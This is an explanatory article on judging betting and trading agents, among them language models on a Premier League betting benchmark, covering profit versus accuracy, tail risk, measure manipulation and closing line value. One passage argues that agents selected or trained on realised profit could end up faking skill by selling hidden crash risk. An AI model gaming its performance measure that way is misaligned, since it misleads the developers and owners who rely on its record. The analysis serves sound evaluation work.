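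Models had to place at least one bet per matchday, but the bet could be as small as a penny. The benchmark scores them by the change in the logarithm of the bankroll. A run that ends with no money has a log score of minus infinity, so the paper's main results use ordinary percentage returns. Five models completed five runs each, starting from the equivalent of £100,000.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Average number of bets | Log score minus the market's, per bet |
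|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 | −0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 | −0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 | −0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 | −0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 | −0.080 |

Every model lost money on average. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended in ruin. Much of this is because all five models gave less accurate probabilities than the odds implied on the bets they placed (last column). The models with the largest gaps in accuracy also lost the most money.

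At full Kelly stakes, a gap of 0.016 per bet would lose more than 80% of a bankroll over 115 bets, even without a bookmaker's margin. GPT-5.4 lost far less, probably because it staked far less. In one run, it concluded that it couldn't beat the market and made penny bets for the rest of the season. That was sensible, but it means the return reflects small stakes as well as forecasting.

Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but many didn't follow it. In seven runs the model wrote code for Kelly stakes but never used it to place bets, and in nine runs it had no principled staking rule. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for quarter-Kelly stakes, but repeated formatting errors kept the model from using it. That run ended with an accidental bet of about £114,000, 98% of the remaining bankroll, on Burnley against Luton.

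Other failures affected the forecasts. In 22 runs the model had no general method for newly promoted teams, which had little or no recent record in the league. One GLM-5 run found that its data contained no matches for Luton and stopped betting on that club, but kept betting on the other two promoted teams. Another correctly attributed its losses, in three notes, to a fixed 25% chance of a draw and too much weight on home advantage, but fixed neither problem. Runs that kept updating their approach lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for runs that never did.

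Grady and colleagues also tested people, giving each a week to build a model. Someone with two years' experience of football modelling made 39 bets and gained 5.1%. A deep-learning researcher with no betting experience lost 4.3%. These are single results, and the first person's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money over those 39 bets. They are weak evidence that people do better than AI, especially since three of the AI runs gained more than 20%.

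A 52-point checklist that the researchers drew up with experts from betting funds provides clearer evidence that the models could have done better. It awards points for methods such as fractional Kelly staking. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 26.5%. When the researchers gave it the checklist, its score rose to 55.0% and its average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%. Giving it more than 30 research papers or a different software framework did not help.

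The benchmark is hard because the odds included a 5.3% margin, the Premier League is one of the most efficient betting markets, and the odds may have reflected team news that the models didn't have. All 25 runs covered the same season, so they don't show how a model would do in another year. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 was not statistically significant.

The models' training data may also have included some of the match results. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it remembered Burnley losing 3–0 to Manchester City, then wrote that it had to rely on a statistical model instead. The researchers had told the models to follow a rules-based strategy and found no sign of cheating. Such leakage would normally raise returns, so it can't easily explain the losses. All five models date from early 2026, and stronger ones have come out since, so these returns don't show how well current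 models would bet.

### Does profit measure forecasting skill?

The argument for scoring forecasters by profit is that it gives no credit for repeating what everyone already believes. A forecaster who copies an accurate market gets an excellent Brier score but has no reason to bet. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* therefore treats market return as a measure of advantage over the consensus, separate from accuracy. Grady and colleagues add that agents must turn predictions into useful actions, and that even a model more accurate than the public can go broke if it misjudges its edge on some bets.

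Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object that profit also reflects timing, stakes and appetite for risk. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how large the effect of those factors can be. They applied different betting rules to their trading agent's existing Polymarket forecasts, without changing any probability.

| Rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast that implied an edge | 58 | −10.7% |
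| Same trades, stakes proportional to the gap between forecast and price | 58 | −55.5% |
| Filtered trades, $10 each | 42 | −4.7% |
| Filtered trades, quarter-Kelly stakes with limits | 42 | +15.9% |

The filter removed trades with old prices, low confidence, few available offers or too much money already on the same event. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Trading on them lost more than half the money staked under one set of rules and made a profit under another.

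The sample is too small to show that the winning rule would work again. The rule made $131 on $820 staked, but some of the positions had not settled, so Wang and colleagues valued them at market prices. They also tested their own trading rules on their own agent's forecasts. The experiment still supports the critics, because it shows that the return on a fixed set of forecasts can change sign with the betting rule.

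An evaluator can remove differences in staking by applying one rule to all forecasters, as Prophet Arena does, but the ranking then depends on the rule. Flat stakes reward any forecast on the right side of the price, however exaggerated, while full Kelly stakes penalise exaggeration heavily. With full Kelly stakes at the market price, profit measured as log growth is also a measure of accuracy, because it equals the forecaster's log score minus the market's.

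Under other staking rules, a forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still make money. Hubáček and Šír analyse this case in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020). What matters is whether the model makes the same mistakes as the market. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.50, the price is always wrong by five points and the forecast is always wrong by ten:

| Price | Forecast | Purchase | Average profit per contract |
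|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.60 | Yes at 0.45 | +0.05 |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | No at 0.45 | +0.05 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | No at 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | Yes at 0.55 | −0.05 |

The forecast's squared error is four times the price's. But a bettor who buys only when the forecast and the price differ by 15 points makes money on every purchase, on average. If the forecast always erred in the same direction as the price, only the last two rows would occur and every purchase would lose money.

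Hubáček and Šír therefore trained models to be both accurate and less correlated with the market. On data from a highly efficient betting market, this approach consistently increased profits, and it produced a positive total return when combined with a staking method from portfolio theory.

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, staking more on larger disagreements with the market made the losses much worse. The forecast in the example above is always wrong by the same amount, so a large gap between it and the price means that the price is wrong too. Real forecasts vary in how wrong they are, so the largest gaps may be the forecaster's worst mistakes.

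Accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing between betting models before risking any money. Two models can predict the same outcome when only one of them implies that the contract is worth buying, as with the earlier forecasts of 55% and 95%. Zimmermann (2017), in *Wages of wins*, found in tests on American basketball and football that high accuracy didn't always bring high payouts, because it mattered which kinds of match a model predicted correctly.

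*A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Sports Betting* (2024) reports Walsh and Joshi's finding that a model optimised for calibration earned average returns 69.86% higher than one optimised for accuracy. That figure alone doesn't show whether either model made a profit. Wang and colleagues cite a similar result by Jang, Kim and Zhang, who found that training a language model to predict market outcomes more accurately could make its trading results worse. The most accurate agent lost 14.8%.

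Good calibration doesn't guarantee a profit either. In Prophet Arena, 18 of the 23 models were better calibrated than the market baseline, and all 18 lost money.

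## Large losses that are rare or have not happened yet

Measures that weight results by odds and stake count a loss at its full size, but only after it happens. Until the agent that buys favourites loses a bet, it will look successful on every measure of realised profit. Financial economists have studied the same problem in hedge funds, investment pools that face few restrictions on what they trade and need to disclose little about it.

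### Capital Decimation Partners

*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) calculated how an invented fund, Capital Decimation Partners, would have performed at actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999.

| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
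| Total return | 2,721.3% | 367.1% |

The fund's only strategy was to sell put options on the S&P 500. A put pays its buyer if the index ends below a set level, so the seller is in effect insuring the buyer against a market fall. The fund sold puts that expired within three months and had set levels about 7% below the index at the time of sale. Most of them expired worthless, and the fund kept what the buyers had paid. This takes no forecasting skill, and Lo remarks that few investors would pay hedge fund fees for it if they knew how it worked.

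Selling insurance can be a sound business. Lo points out that reinsurance companies take similar risks, but they know the probable losses and hold reserves to match. An investor who sees only the fund's returns can't tell how large a reserve the fund needs.

### Sharpe ratio, drawdown and expected shortfall

Investors commonly use three measures that take risk into account:

- Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on a safe asset) ÷ standard deviation of returns. Higher is better.
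- Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in an account's value from a peak to a later low, usually as a percentage of the peak.
- Expected shortfall, or conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst outcomes, often the worst 5%. The related value at risk gives only the point at which the worst 5% begins, so it doesn't show how much larger the losses beyond that point are.

All three depend on whether the record includes a bad period. Applied to Lo's monthly returns for Capital Decimation Partners, they give very different results before and after August 1998, when a Russian debt default unsettled markets worldwide:

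| | January 1992 to July 1998 | January 1992 to December 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Months with a loss | 2 of 79 | 6 of 96 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | about 3.2 | 1.94 |
| Maximum drawdown | 2.8% | 31.5% |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of months | 0.6% | 10.2% |

After six and a half years, the fund's largest drawdown was 2.8%, but two months later that figure had grown more than tenfold. The fund recovered within another two months, and its Sharpe ratio over the full period was still twice the S&P 500's 0.98.

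The record of the bettor who buys favourites can change just as abruptly. The next table shows the results in money, assuming one contract per bet.

| | Favourite buyer, 20 wins | Favourite buyer, 19 wins and 1 loss | Long-shot buyer, 5 wins and 15 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total profit | +0.60 | −0.40 | +1.00 |
| Sharpe ratio per bet | infinite | −0.09 | +0.12 |
| Maximum drawdown | 0 | 0.97 | 0.60 or more |
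| 5% expected shortfall | a gain of 0.03 | a loss of 0.97 | a loss of 0.20 |

With 20 wins, every bet earns the same profit, so the standard deviation is zero and the Sharpe ratio is infinite. The drawdown is also zero, and even the worst outcome is a gain. A single loss would reverse the judgment an evaluator draws from each of these measures. The records with losses match each trader's true win rate, so an evaluator with a long enough record would correctly prefer the long-shot buyer.

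### How to manipulate a performance measure

A manager who knows how investors measure performance can choose a strategy that scores well without being good. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) worked out which strategy gives a manager with no skill the highest expected Sharpe ratio. The ratio counts all variation in returns as risk, even variation among gains, so a manager can raise it by giving up the largest gains in exchange for a steady income. To maximize the expected ratio, the manager sells both the chance of large gains and insurance against large falls, which produces regular modest profits and occasional large losses.

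For comparison, the paper calculates the Sharpe ratio of an imaginary analyst who always knows which half of the firms in each industry will do better over the next year. On US data from 1981 to 1999, the analyst never has a losing year and typically gains about 64% a year in a single industry. Combining all the industries gives a Sharpe ratio of 4.26. By July 1998, Capital Decimation Partners had a Sharpe ratio fairly close to that with no foresight.

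This has misled real investors. Goetzmann and colleagues cite press reports about Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted in 1998 of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. It appears to have sold puts on US share indices, and its manager reportedly said it would lose money only if the underlying shares fell more than 30%. The Chicago Art Institute lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

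Managers can also game the ratio without options. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, describes two ways. A manager can spread reported losses over several periods, which lowers the standard deviation without changing the average return. A manager who has a lucky start can also move everything into safe assets for the rest of the period, which protects the score even if investors would be better off taking some risk.

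The same four economists who analysed the Sharpe ratio proposed a remedy in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). Their manipulation-proof measure is

score = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln(average of [(1 + r)/(1 + s)]^(1 − ρ))

Here r is the return in each period, s is the return on a safe asset, Δt is the length of a period in years, and ρ sets how heavily the measure penalises risk. Researchers usually choose a ρ between 2 and 4. The score is the yearly return above the safe rate that a riskless investment would need to be as attractive as the one being scored. As ρ approaches 1, the score becomes log growth relative to the safe asset.

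Large losses lower the score by more than equally large gains raise it, so adding risk without adding return lowers the score. Each period also counts separately, so a manager gains nothing by changing risk after a good or bad start. As a result, according to Rácz, an uninformed manager can't expect to improve the score by departing from the market benchmark.

The two invented traders show what the measure does and doesn't correct. The calculations set ρ to 3 and the safe return to zero, and treat each bet as one period.

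| | Share of bankroll staked | Average return per bet | Manipulation-proof score per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-shot buyer, long run | 1% | +0.25% | +0.18% |
| Favourite buyer, long run | 1% | −0.021% | −0.021% |
| Favourite buyer, long run | 50% | −1.0% | −5.7% |
| Favourite buyer, after 20 wins | 1% | +0.031% | +0.031% |

In the long run, the measure ranks the traders correctly and heavily penalises the favourite buyer for staking half its bankroll. At a stake of 1%, the penalty for risk almost disappears. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, found the same pattern in simulated returns. With a ρ of 3 and a monthly standard deviation of 6%, shifting skewness, a standard measure of asymmetry, by one unit towards large losses raised the penalty for risk by only about 3%. The effect was much larger when returns varied more or ρ was higher.

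The last row shows a more serious limitation. The measure protects against strategies that exploit the formula, but it uses only realised returns. After 20 wins, the favourite buyer has a positive score because there is no loss to penalise. Capital Decimation Partners also scores well, at about 3.4% a month compared with about 1.3% for the S&P 500, before subtracting the safe return. These scores use an approximation that Rácz describes, which at a ρ of 3 is the average return minus the variance.

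A related measure, the doubt ratio, can help detect suspiciously smooth records. It is the level of risk aversion an investor would need to reject a fund's returns, and an extremely high value suggests manipulation. Rácz reports that Brown and colleagues found ratios above 150 in 34 of 1,710 hedge funds, and that other statistical tests flagged 80% of those 34. The favourite buyer's run of 20 wins has an infinite doubt ratio, so this test would catch it. But the ratio for Capital Decimation Partners is only about 20, because its returns varied considerably from month to month.

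### Imitating a skilled manager

An unskilled manager can match a skilled manager's returns for years. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) illustrates this with a manager called Oz, who starts a fund with $100 million.

1. Oz sells about 111 contracts, each of which pays $1 million if an event with a 10% chance happens during the year. At a fair price of $100,000 each, they bring in about $11.1 million.
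2. He puts the whole $111.1 million into government bonds that yield 4%, so he can pay if the event happens.
3. With a 90% chance, the event doesn't happen and the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million, a gain of 15.5%.
4. With a 10% chance, Oz has to pay $111 million and the investors are left with about $4.5 million.

The fund has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of surviving five years. Oz charges the usual fees of 2% of the fund and 20% of returns above the benchmark, and his expected earnings over the five years exceed $19 million.

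The general result follows from the fact that fair bets can't change the expected value of a fund. If a series of fair bets either multiplies the money by M or loses everything, the chance of success must be 1/M. The trader who bought at 0.20 and sold at 0.21 relied on the same arithmetic. An unskilled manager can therefore beat a benchmark by a fraction a every year for T years with probability 1/(1 + a)^T:

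| Excess return per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

This is simple to do in a prediction market. Someone who puts their entire bankroll into one fairly priced 0.97 contract each year gains 3.1% each time it wins, and has a 74% chance of winning ten years in a row. The table also shows that high returns over long periods are hard to fake, so a track record is still some evidence, though it is weakest when the returns are modest and steady.

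Changing how managers are paid doesn't solve the problem. If investors pay only at the end of ten years, a manager imitating a 3% excess return still has a 74% chance of being paid. If managers must invest their own money in the fund, they may be able to offset that stake with other trades.

Foster and Young show that a penalty for poor results large enough to deter unskilled managers also deters skilled ones. Suppose each manager must deposit $10 million and forfeits it if the fund collapses. A skilled manager who can earn 3% a year above the benchmark could have made an extra $3.4 million by investing that deposit privately for ten years, so the fees must be worth at least that much. An unskilled imitator, who has a 74.4% chance of earning the fees and a 25.6% chance of losing the deposit, also breaks even when the fees are $3.4 million. Any fee that attracts the skilled manager therefore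 attracts the imitator, provided the imitator cares only about expected profit.

A later paper, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on their returns alone. Postponing bonuses or reclaiming them after losses doesn't prevent manipulation unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies. The abstract of another version says that, by contrast, managers can't manipulate some performance measures. Both results can hold because a score can fall without limit after a disaster, while a manager can lose no more than the fees and the deposit.

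The argument also applies to AI agents that developers select or reward by their returns. If a company tested 100 unskilled agents that all imitated a 3% excess return in this way, it could expect about 74 of them to have perfect ten-year records. The agents would not have to intend to deceive anyone. Foster and Young note that human managers may follow such strategies unwittingly, and training an agent on realised profit could likewise favour these strategies. An AI agent also has no deposit to lose unless its developer provides one.

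### What a clean record can exclude

Statistics sets a limit on how much an evaluator can learn from the absence of disasters. If each trial has a chance p of disaster, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which is approximately

highest plausible disaster rate = 3/n

Drug researchers use this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, it works for samples of more than 30.

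| Clean trials | Highest plausible disaster rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 runs without a disaster, a disaster rate of 1% is still barely plausible, because about one in 20 agents with that rate would have the same record.

The rule shows how many straight wins a buyer of expensive contracts needs to demonstrate a profit. At a price of 0.97, the buyer breaks even by losing 3% of bets, so it takes about 100 straight wins to show that the true loss rate is lower. At 0.99, it takes about 300. After 20 wins, the loss rate could still be up to 14% by the exact calculation, far too high for a profit. Capital Decimation Partners survived 96 months, so the chance of a loss that destroyed the fund could still have been about 3% a month, or roughly one every two and a half years.

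Measuring a rare event's frequency takes even more data than setting an upper limit on it. Lo calculates that estimating an annual probability of 5% with a standard error of one percentage point would require 475 years of observations.

The rule of three assumes independent trials and a constant disaster rate. An agent that makes a decision every 15 minutes can record 300 clean decisions in a little over three days, but if markets were calm throughout, those decisions reveal little about how it would handle a crash. Evaluators can apply the rule to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends for drug trials. If only 50 of 300 clean runs took place in turbulent markets, the upper limit on the disaster rate in those markets is 6%, not 1%. The rule also gives no limit on the size of a loss.

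### Tail measures for language-model traders

Recent benchmarks for AI traders report drawdown alongside returns, and the two can rank models differently. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on options trading with 2025 market data. In one task, the models had to protect a shareholding against losses. Seven reduced the average maximum drawdown, by 1.45 to 9.19 percentage points, but all eight earned less than they would have by holding the shares. GPT-5.6-Terra reduced the drawdown most and also gave up the most return, 13.65 points. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much the owner fears a crash. Each average covers only five assets, so the differences between models are uncertain.

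In another task, the models traded around company earnings announcements. Only GPT-5.6-Terra had a positive average return, 0.40%, but its median return was −0.68%. Its returns therefore resembled the long-shot buyer's, with frequent losses and a few large gains, although its average was not significantly different from zero.

*AlphaForgeBench* (2026), which asks models to design trading strategies, also found that the models' ranking depended on the measure of risk. DeepSeek-V3.2's strategies had the lowest maximum drawdown, 11.4%, compared with 17.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek ranked first on the Calmar ratio, which divides the annual return by the maximum drawdown, but not on Sharpe-type ratios. These drawdowns come from historical prices, so a strategy that sells crash insurance could do well on both kinds of ratio if the test period had no crash.

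Simulation can include losses that have never happened. *To Trade or Not to Trade* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents build a statistical model of a market, simulate many price paths and calculate expected shortfall from them. The paper warns that standard risk measures are known to understate extreme losses, and adds extreme value theory, which uses the largest observed movements to estimate the chance of even larger ones. The result still depends on the market model. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that classical risk measures assume that the pattern of returns doesn't change and that correlations between assets are known.

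### Examining open positions

An evaluator who can see an agent's open positions can spot the risk of a large loss before it happens. On a prediction market, the price paid for a bet determines how much the agent can gain or lose, and therefore how low the probability of losing must be for the bet to make sense. The evaluator still has to estimate the actual probability of losing.

Options require a stress test, which calculates what the positions would be worth after a specified shock. Capital Decimation Partners began in December 1991 with $10 million. According to Lo's records, it sold 2,300 puts, each covering 100 units of the index, for about $1.06 million. The index stood at 387, and the puts paid out below 360. If the index had fallen 19%, to about 312, and stayed there until the puts expired, the fund would have lost all its capital. The S&P 500 had fallen by about 20% in a single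 day in October 1987. An investor who ran this test on the first day would have seen the danger, which the fund's 8.1% return for the first month did not reveal.

Stress tests also need to account for bets that can fail together. Suppose an agent puts 5% of its account into each of 20 contracts, and each has a 5% chance of losing. If the events are independent, the chance of losing half the account or more is less than one in 10 million. If the contracts all depend on the same event, the chance of losing everything is 5%. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for AI share traders, reports a concentration index, which is the sum of the squared portfolio weights. The index is 0.05 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the difference in risk.

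Past correlations can be equally misleading. Lo describes two funds that are unrelated except when a shock hits both, which has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in each period. The correlation between their returns is less than 1% overall but about 91% when the shock occurs. An evaluator therefore has to ask what could make several positions fail at once, even if they have never failed together before.

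Position limits reduce the possible loss when nobody can estimate its probability. LiveOption checks every order against margin requirements and position limits before executing it. But a limit on each market is not enough if the markets are related. Under Prediction Arena's cap of 15% per market, an agent could put its whole account into seven contracts that all depend on the same storm. A limit on the total loss from any one event would prevent this.

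Even a complete list of positions may not reveal how an agent will behave in a crisis. Lo's second invented fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, holds only stocks and borrowed or lent cash. When one stock fell from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund increased its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. Its trading rule reproduces the payoff from selling a put, although the trades look like those of an investor buying at low prices. If the fund traded 500 stocks this way, an investor would find the risk hard to detect from the positions alone. Unlike that investor, an evaluator of an AI agent can run a copy of it through a simulated crash and observe whether it keeps buying.

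## Closing line value in sports betting

An evaluator can calculate closing line value as soon as an event begins, before anyone knows the result. The measure compares the odds a bettor took with the closing odds, the last ones on offer before the start:

closing line value = odds taken ÷ closing odds − 1

Suppose a bettor backs a tennis player at 2.10 and the odds fall to 2.00 by the start of the match. The closing line value is 2.10 ÷ 2.00 − 1, or 5%. If the player wins, the bettor collects 5% more than someone who bet the same amount at the closing odds.

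The closing odds include the bookmaker's margin, so beating them doesn't always mean getting a good price. If the opponent closes at 1.80, removing the margin by simple division gives the player a 47.4% chance, or fair odds of 2.11. The margin-free closing line value is then 2.10 ÷ 2.11 − 1, or −0.5%.

If the player's true chance is 47.4%, this second figure is also the bettor's edge. Matter of Stats' *Do You Have Closing Line Value?* uses the stricter definition, under which a bet has positive value only if the closing price implies a positive expected return.

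The term comes from American point-spread betting, in which a bet on the favourite wins only if the favourite wins by more than a set number of points. The number of points usually moves instead of the odds. Someone who backs an underdog with a 7.5-point head start has beaten the closing line by a point if the head start is down to 6.5 points when betting closes.

### Why bettors trust the last price

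Bookmakers change their odds in response to news and to the bets they receive. The closing odds have had the most time to absorb both, so in theory they should be the most accurate. The betting analyst Joseph Buchdahl makes this argument in *Closing Line Value (CLV) demystified by expert Joseph Buchdahl*. He considers Pinnacle the most accurate bookmaker because it accepts bets from successful bettors, while most of its competitors restrict or ban them. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* uses Pinnacle's closing odds for its later seasons and notes that they are harder to beat than opening odds.

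Prices can become only slightly more accurate over the last day before a game. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (Angelini and De Angelis, 2026) examines Kalshi's prices for 1,421 professional basketball games. The average Brier score fell from 0.204 a day before the game to 0.199 just before the start, a statistically significant improvement. The direction of the price change also helped predict the winner. When a team's price rose by 10 percentage points over that day, its chance of winning was about 13 points higher than the earlier price alone suggested.

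### Less noise than profit

Closing line value needs far fewer bets than profit to reveal an edge. For a one-unit bet at odds O:

- profit = O × x − 1, where x is 1 if the bet wins and 0 if it loses
- margin-free closing line value = O × c − 1, where c is the closing probability

Suppose c is unbiased, so that a bettor's selections with a closing probability of 40% win 40% of the time, and likewise for every other value. Profit and closing line value then have the same average, but profit varies more:

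variance of profit = variance of closing line value + average of O² × c(1 − c)

The last term is the luck that remains after the event begins. At even odds, O is 2 and c is close to 0.5, so this term is about 4 × 0.25, or 1, which makes the standard deviation of profit about 100% of the stake. Buchdahl puts the standard deviation of closing line value at about 10% for the same kind of bet.

Take a bettor with a 2% edge at even odds, whose closing line value has a standard deviation of 8%. For a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting the edge, the sample-size formula used for market-relative scores gives:

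- from profit: 6.185 × 1² ÷ 0.02² = about 15,500 bets
- from closing odds: 6.185 × 0.08² ÷ 0.02² = about 100 bets

At ten bets a day, the profit test takes more than four years and the closing line test takes ten days. Buchdahl suggests that a bettor with a 5% edge may need as few as 50 bets to show that they are beating the closing odds, compared with several thousand to show that their profit isn't luck. A change in closing line value can also quickly show a bettor that a method has stopped working.

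A betting strategy can profit largely through luck. *Not feeling the buzz*, a 2023 correction study, re-examined a published tennis-betting strategy and found that, at bookmaker Bet365's odds, most of the reported return came from a single bet on Hercog to beat Doi in March 2019. Without that bet, both versions of the strategy lost money.

A sample as small as a hundred bets can show that a bettor beats the closing odds, but not that those odds are right. If the odds are wrong by 2% in the bettor's favour, a bettor with no edge will appear to have one, and collecting more bets won't remove the error.

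### Do closing odds match results?

*A view from the Pinnacle* tested Pinnacle's odds for 22 European football leagues by treating them as correct and checking whether the implied profits appeared. It removed the margin from the odds, then simulated a $1 bet whenever another bookmaker offered better odds than the resulting fair odds.

| Pinnacle odds used | Seasons | Bets | Expected return | Realised return |
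|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-closing | 2012/13 onwards | 31,247 | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| Closing | 2019/20 onwards | 23,418 | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Closing | 2023/24 onwards | 6,806 | 4.2% | 1.9% |

The close agreement in the first row covers 14 seasons, but the odds were collected on Friday and Tuesday afternoons, not at the start of each match. Buchdahl reports a similar result for his own betting system, which also relies on Pinnacle. It returned 3.4% over nearly 20,000 bets, against an expected 4.0%.

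The last row could mean that Pinnacle's closing odds have become less accurate. The article also suggests luck, or that bettors who exploit price differences between bookmakers may be pushing Pinnacle's odds in the wrong direction. If the typical odds were even or longer, the standard error for 6,806 bets is at least 1.2 percentage points, so the shortfall of 2.3 points is less than two standard errors. The 2023/24 starting point was also chosen after seeing where the results began to deteriorate, which makes luck more plausible.

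Another test is whether a statistical model can improve on the closing price. In *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, Pitcan (2026) built a model of goals in Italy's Serie A and tested it on 2,660 matches. The market price, with the bookmaker's margin removed, was more accurate than the model in all seven test seasons. The best weighted combination of the two forecasts gave the model zero weight. A model based on shots on target contained information that the goals model lacked, but it also got zero weight when combined with the market price.

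This is good evidence that the closing price already reflected the information in those models, but not that the price was unbiased. For home wins, the goals model was better calibrated than the market, whose probabilities were not quite extreme enough. The market was more accurate overall because it was better at separating likely winners from unlikely ones.

Researchers have also looked for simple rules that beat the bookmakers, such as always backing home underdogs. Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert (2022), in *Efficient Spread Betting Markets*, reviewed 628 tests of such rules in American point-spread betting and similar markets. A bettor there usually risks $11 to win $10 and has to win 52.4% of bets to break even. By the usual standard for a single test, 7% of the rules were significantly profitable. After a correction for the number of rules researchers had tried, none was. The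 most profitable rules also tended to come from the smallest samples, as one would expect if their profits were due to luck.

These results show that simple rules rarely beat the margin, but not that the prices are right. At fair even odds, a bet with a 52.4% chance of winning has an expected profit of 4.8% of the stake, so a price could be wrong by almost that much without giving anyone a profit. Prices do contain some persistent errors, since underdogs beat the spread more than half the time in 20 of 22 tests, though seldom by enough to cover the margin. Errors of that size could easily hide a 2% edge or make one appear where none exists.

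### When the odds move too far

Closing line value also depends on how far the odds move between the bet and the start of the event. If the odds overreact to news, part of a bettor's apparent value comes from an error in the closing price.

Moskowitz, in *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting*, found such overreaction in data on 117,442 betting contracts in American professional sports from 1985 to 2013. On average, game results reversed about half of the price movement between opening and closing. A bettor who gained 4% from such a move would then have a real advantage of only about 2%, before paying the bookmaker's margin.

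Simon's *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook* (2024) also found overreaction in four bookmakers' odds for 3,681 baseball games. For weekend day games, forecasts from the odds at the start of the game were significantly worse than those from 90 minutes earlier. The earlier price would have been a better benchmark for judging bets on these games.

The Kalshi basketball data don't show the same pattern. The chance of winning changed by 13 points for each 10-point change in price, which suggests that prices moved too little, if anything, although the estimate is also compatible with moves of the right size. The studies cover different sports, periods and kinds of market, so it isn't safe to assume that either result holds in a new market.

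The evidence from American football is also mixed. *The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games* (2012) found no significant difference in predictive value between opening and closing lines. The line moved by two points or more in only about 10% of games, so there was little movement to learn from. Using data from the 1972 season alone, Miller and Rapach (2013) found in *An intra-week efficiency analysis of bookie-quoted NFL betting lines in NYC* that the lines became more informative during the week. But according to Alpha Architect's summary, the lines on four prestigious teams were still biased, and the public paid too much attention to the previous weeks' results.

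### Whelan's critique

The economist Karl Whelan argues in *The Truth about Closing Line Value* that many betting guides are largely wrong to treat positive closing line value as a guarantee of long-term profit.

Whelan collected licensed American bookmakers' odds on the winners of 3,670 professional basketball games in the 2022/23 to 2024/25 seasons. He used 34,944 quotes from each of six times, ranging from a full day to ten minutes before each game. He compared every quote with the median of the bookmakers' final odds, without removing the margin. He then sorted the quotes into ten equal groups by closing line value and calculated what a bettor would have earned on each group.

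About half of the quotes had positive value, and they did better than the rest. But three of the five groups with positive value made no profit. The second-best group had an average value of 5% and earned only 0.2%, while the best group earned 11.4%.

The margin accounts for this. Whelan puts it at 4.5%, so a dollar staked at the closing odds returns 95.5 cents on average. For a bettor with better odds,

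expected return = 0.955 × (1 + closing line value) − 1

| Closing line value, margin included | Expected return |
|---|---|
| 0% | −4.5% |
| 2% | −2.6% |
| 4.7% | 0% |
| 5% | +0.3% |
| 8% | +3.1% |

The formula predicts a 0.3% return for the group with 5% value, almost exactly what Whelan found. His data therefore count against the simple version of the measure but support the margin-free version, at least for professional basketball, where he found no favourite–longshot bias.

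The same data show why the usual advice to bet early is incomplete. Among quotes from a full day before the game, the best of the ten groups earned 16% and the worst lost 25%. Bettors could not have known which group a quote belonged to, because Whelan sorted the quotes by odds that were set later. An unskilled bettor who bets early should expect a mixture of all ten groups and an average loss of 4.5%.

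Professional bettors reply that the value has to exceed the bookmaker's margin, or "vig". Spanky, an American bettor and one of the best-known advocates of closing line value, has said that beating the closing line "guarantees you long term success", but he added in a 2021 podcast that you "gotta beat it enough to overcome the bookmaker's vig." Buchdahl builds the same condition into his definition by comparing the odds taken with the margin-free closing price.

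The two sides therefore agree on the arithmetic. Whelan objects that popular advice leaves out the condition, even though applying it shows that most bets with positive closing line value are losing ones. He describes internet forum users encouraging people who have lost money for six months to keep betting because their closing line value is positive. Such a bettor could be unlucky, or could be beating the closing odds by 2% while paying a margin of 4.5%. The quickest way to tell is to remove the margin from the closing odds.

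Whelan also points out that some websites offering this advice earn a share of the losses of customers they refer to bookmakers. Buchdahl's article also promotes a subscription service that alerts bettors to changes in Pinnacle's odds.

### Long shots

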